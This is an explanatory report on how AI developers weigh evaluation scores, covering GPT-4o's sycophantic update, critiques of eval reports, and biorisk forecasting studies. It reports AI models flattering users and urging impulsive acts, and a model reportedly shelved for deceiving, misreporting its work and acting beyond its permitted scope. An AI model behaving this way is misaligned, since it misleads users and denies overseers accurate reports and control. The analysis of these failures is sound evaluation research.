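OpenAI has given an unusually full account of one such case, an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic, or too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

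OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the main kinds of evidence that the company considered before a launch:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness;
- hands-on testing by experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do;
- a short trial with a small number of users, which the company judged by their ratings, preferences and habits.

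The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and now says this was "the wrong call".

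One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge its user trial. Training had therefore probably raised one of the trial's measures, which made the trial a weaker check on the result. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together, in which case testing each change alone could have missed it.

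OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from its scores because it was not measuring the fault. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the bigger mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account. But the user trial recorded real people's reactions, which OpenAI gives as its reason for the launch. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI gave numbers more weight than testers' impressions than that it gave computer-scored tests more weight than human judgement.

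The OpenAI case is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, partly because the public heard about it only after it went wrong. Suppose expert testers have vague doubts about 20 of a company's updates, and one has a serious fault. A company that always trusted its good scores would be right 19 times and wrong once, and outsiders would probably hear only about the mistake. OpenAI has not said how often its testers' doubts prove justified.

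OpenAI also handled flattery much less formally than weapons or hacking. Its tests for problems such as deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches directly, while severe risks had capability thresholds and a review panel. The mistake was easy to notice and reverse. OpenAI recognised it within three days, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and took about 24 hours to complete the withdrawal. A developer that underestimated a model's help with biological weapons might have no warning before the harm occurred. OpenAI's decision concerned a model it already had, so it is weak evidence of how the company forecasts the dangers of later ones.

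OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like this, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against a model is qualitative. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company keeps that promise, because it can delay an update without leaving a public trace.

### Reports that leave out the reasoning

If a developer interprets scores to suit a decision it has already made, its reports may combine high scores with reassuring conclusions and little reasoning to connect them. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found roughly this combination in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The table gives four of his examples.

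| Model and danger | Published results | Company's conclusion | What the report left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Near saturation on one of four tests, level with or above experts on the rest | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Which results would have put it over the threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Does not yet help consistently or completely at key stages | Any comparison with people |
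| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Scores on several tests, many with thresholds | Below the level of concern, unlike Claude Opus 4 | Which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, hacking | 70% on professional-level challenges | Not successful enough to be dangerous | What score would be high enough |

A conclusion without a stated pass mark gives outsiders little information. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If the company would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous model safe 90% of the time, a report that the model is safe lowers the outsider's estimate only to 19%. If a firm pass mark meant that the company would call a dangerous model safe only 20% of the time, the same report would lower the estimate to 5%.

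Developers also have some freedom in how they score a test. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed the model several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had scored the older model at 0.51. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

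These examples show how much depends on the evaluator's choices. Google DeepMind's recalculation made its own model look more capable, so not all of the examples suggest that a company is hiding danger.

Missing detail can also have innocent explanations. Ho and Berg accept that a full description of a biology test might help an attacker, but they doubt that this explains every omission, because companies also leave out information that seems harmless, such as who did the red-teaming. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post found Anthropic's high thresholds defensible if current tests provide almost no evidence about real ability, but could not see why Anthropic would then judge Claude Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 not.

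Stein-Perlman examined what companies published, and their safety teams may have had good unpublished reasons for their judgements. His review is strong evidence that outsiders could not check those judgements, but much weaker evidence that the companies had decided in advance. He also wrote that he did not expect test results to have much effect on safeguards, training or release decisions. If he is right, misleading scores cannot distort those decisions much either, though they may still reassure governments and the public.

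### Judgement after a test saturates

When a test is saturated, developers need other evidence. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not mention this in its report on the Claude 4 models and described them simply as below the threshold. He concedes that Anthropic may have had a good reason, but someone who read only the later report could have been falsely reassured.

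To assess models' ability in AI research, Anthropic's reports have relied partly on staff surveys and general judgement. Staff can watch a model work on real problems for weeks, which reveals weaknesses that a short test would miss. But a survey measures only their opinions. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a junior researcher's job, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of all its staff think it can. It cannot be as confident that the 20 are right, because they use the same tools, have probably seen the same scores, and have an interest in the company's success.

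Anthropic has also produced an index of how far its AI research is automated, using ratings from its own models. An index like this replaces human judgement with another automated measure, and it can rise because the work has changed or because the rater has. Suppose an older model estimates that AI leads 10% of a company's projects. Six months later, a newer model estimates 24% for the current projects and 15% for the earlier ones. On the newer model's scale, the rise is 9 points instead of 14. A developer can correct for this by having the same model rate both periods, but people still need to check whether that model's standard is sensible.

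### Decisions to act before the danger is certain

Some developers have treated inconclusive results as a reason for caution. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic called its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action", prompted by continued improvements in its models' knowledge and abilities. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift measured in a test translated into real-world uplift. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without knowing whether the model had reached that level.

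These decisions suggest that developers do not always treat an ambiguous score as reassuring. In both cases stronger test results prompted the precautions, so the decisions do not show that developers ignore scores.

Both companies could also add safeguards and still release the model. Suppose a developer would lose 1 unit of value by adding stricter safeguards, which would prevent 20 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance of danger is above 5%. If the developer would lose 10 units by cancelling the release, and this would prevent the same harm, cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. A developer that readily adds safeguards may therefore need much stronger evidence of danger before it cancels a release.

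Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work.

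Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it does not name. The newspaper calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

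Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A company that looked only at capability scores would have had good reason to release the model. OpenAI plans to investigate the decline in behaviour and keep refining the underlying model.

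This is the best piece of evidence against Stein-Perlman's expectation that test results would rarely affect decisions. But OpenAI was acting on bad results, so the case does not show whether it would now overrule good results because its testers had doubts, as it wished it had done with GPT-4o. The press reports don't include scores or pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was or how much of the testing was automated.

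Circumstances also made caution easier for OpenAI. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was not giving up its only leading model. It was also under scrutiny for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and another failure so soon afterwards would probably have been unusually damaging.

### How much a test result changes a forecast

A developer's actual decisions do not show what it would have done if the scores had been different. Researchers can get some evidence by asking people for a forecast, then asking what their forecast would be if a model achieved a particular result.

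The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table shows the experts' median forecasts under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
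|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and sellers of synthetic genetic material must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

A high score on a set of questions raised the experts' median forecast about as much as the assumption that half of non-experts could make a live virus, even though the second is much closer to the harm itself. The experts may have taken a high score as a sign of fast progress in general, but they may also have given the test too much weight. In the 2025 laboratory trial, held later, novices with AI models completed far less practical work than forecasters expected.

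*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Participants therefore underestimated progress on the automated test, though they may have given too much weight to its significance.

The experts' estimate of 0.3% depended partly on that mistake. If q is the chance that AI matches the virologists, a consistent forecaster's overall risk is

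overall risk = q × (risk if AI matches them) + (1 − q) × (risk if it does not).

A forecaster who gave both median answers, an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, must have thought that result unlikely by early 2026, the date the question specified. Its probability, q, can be at most 20%, because a higher value would make the risk without the result negative. If q is 10%, the risk without the result is about 0.17%. Once the result occurred, the forecaster would have to raise the forecast to 1.5% to be consistent, unless other evidence had lowered it.

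A later survey suggests that forecasts may not have risen that much. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched the virologists months earlier. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the median.

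The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different samples. Some developers had strengthened their safeguards between the surveys, which the experts in the first study thought would reduce the risk. But people may also change their forecasts less after a real result than they say they would after an imagined one.

The laboratory result itself had a modest effect. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 1.3% when they imagined a future trial in which half the participants succeeded.

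Virologists overestimated how well novices with AI would do, and by more than superforecasters did. The median virologist predicted that 40% would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for superforecasters and an actual rate of 5.2%. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If it is real, a developer that asks virologists to interpret a biology score may also need people with a record of accurate forecasting.

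Another approach is to calculate the effect of a test result step by step, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does using historical cases, expert estimates and the record of comparable events. The paper considers a case in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the other steps in an attack also finds a significant effect. A published summary estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which it equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. The estimates are highly uncertain, but critics can dispute a particular step in the calculation instead of an expert's overall impression.

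Forecasters do not find every test informative. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

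Both groups thought they would learn little from AI outperforming people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027. One participant added that developers would probably tailor training to the benchmark to some extent, even unintentionally. A benchmark can therefore lose its influence on forecasts once people expect models to saturate it, even if they haven't yet done so.

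The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about harm, even though they agreed about the pace of AI progress. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as an unprecedented fall in global energy use, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap did not close when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR considers these results only suggestive because the sample was so small.

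An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study measured how far evidence could reduce this kind of disagreement. Eleven people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

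The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If nobody found such abilities by 2030, the worried group would be somewhat reassured, because models would have improved for years without showing them.

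The researchers expected one of the top questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median forecasters by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement came from assumptions that a capability test cannot settle by 2030, such as how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. Test results may therefore influence a forecast about one weapon much more than a forecast about AI risk as a whole.

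None of these studies tested developers' own decisions. METR, for example, chose its experts for their experience of AI research or forecasting, and none of them had to decide whether to release a model. No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of safety staff who were shown different scores for the same model. Developers see confidential results, discuss them in groups and face the consequences of a delayed launch, so they may respond to scores differently from the people in these surveys.
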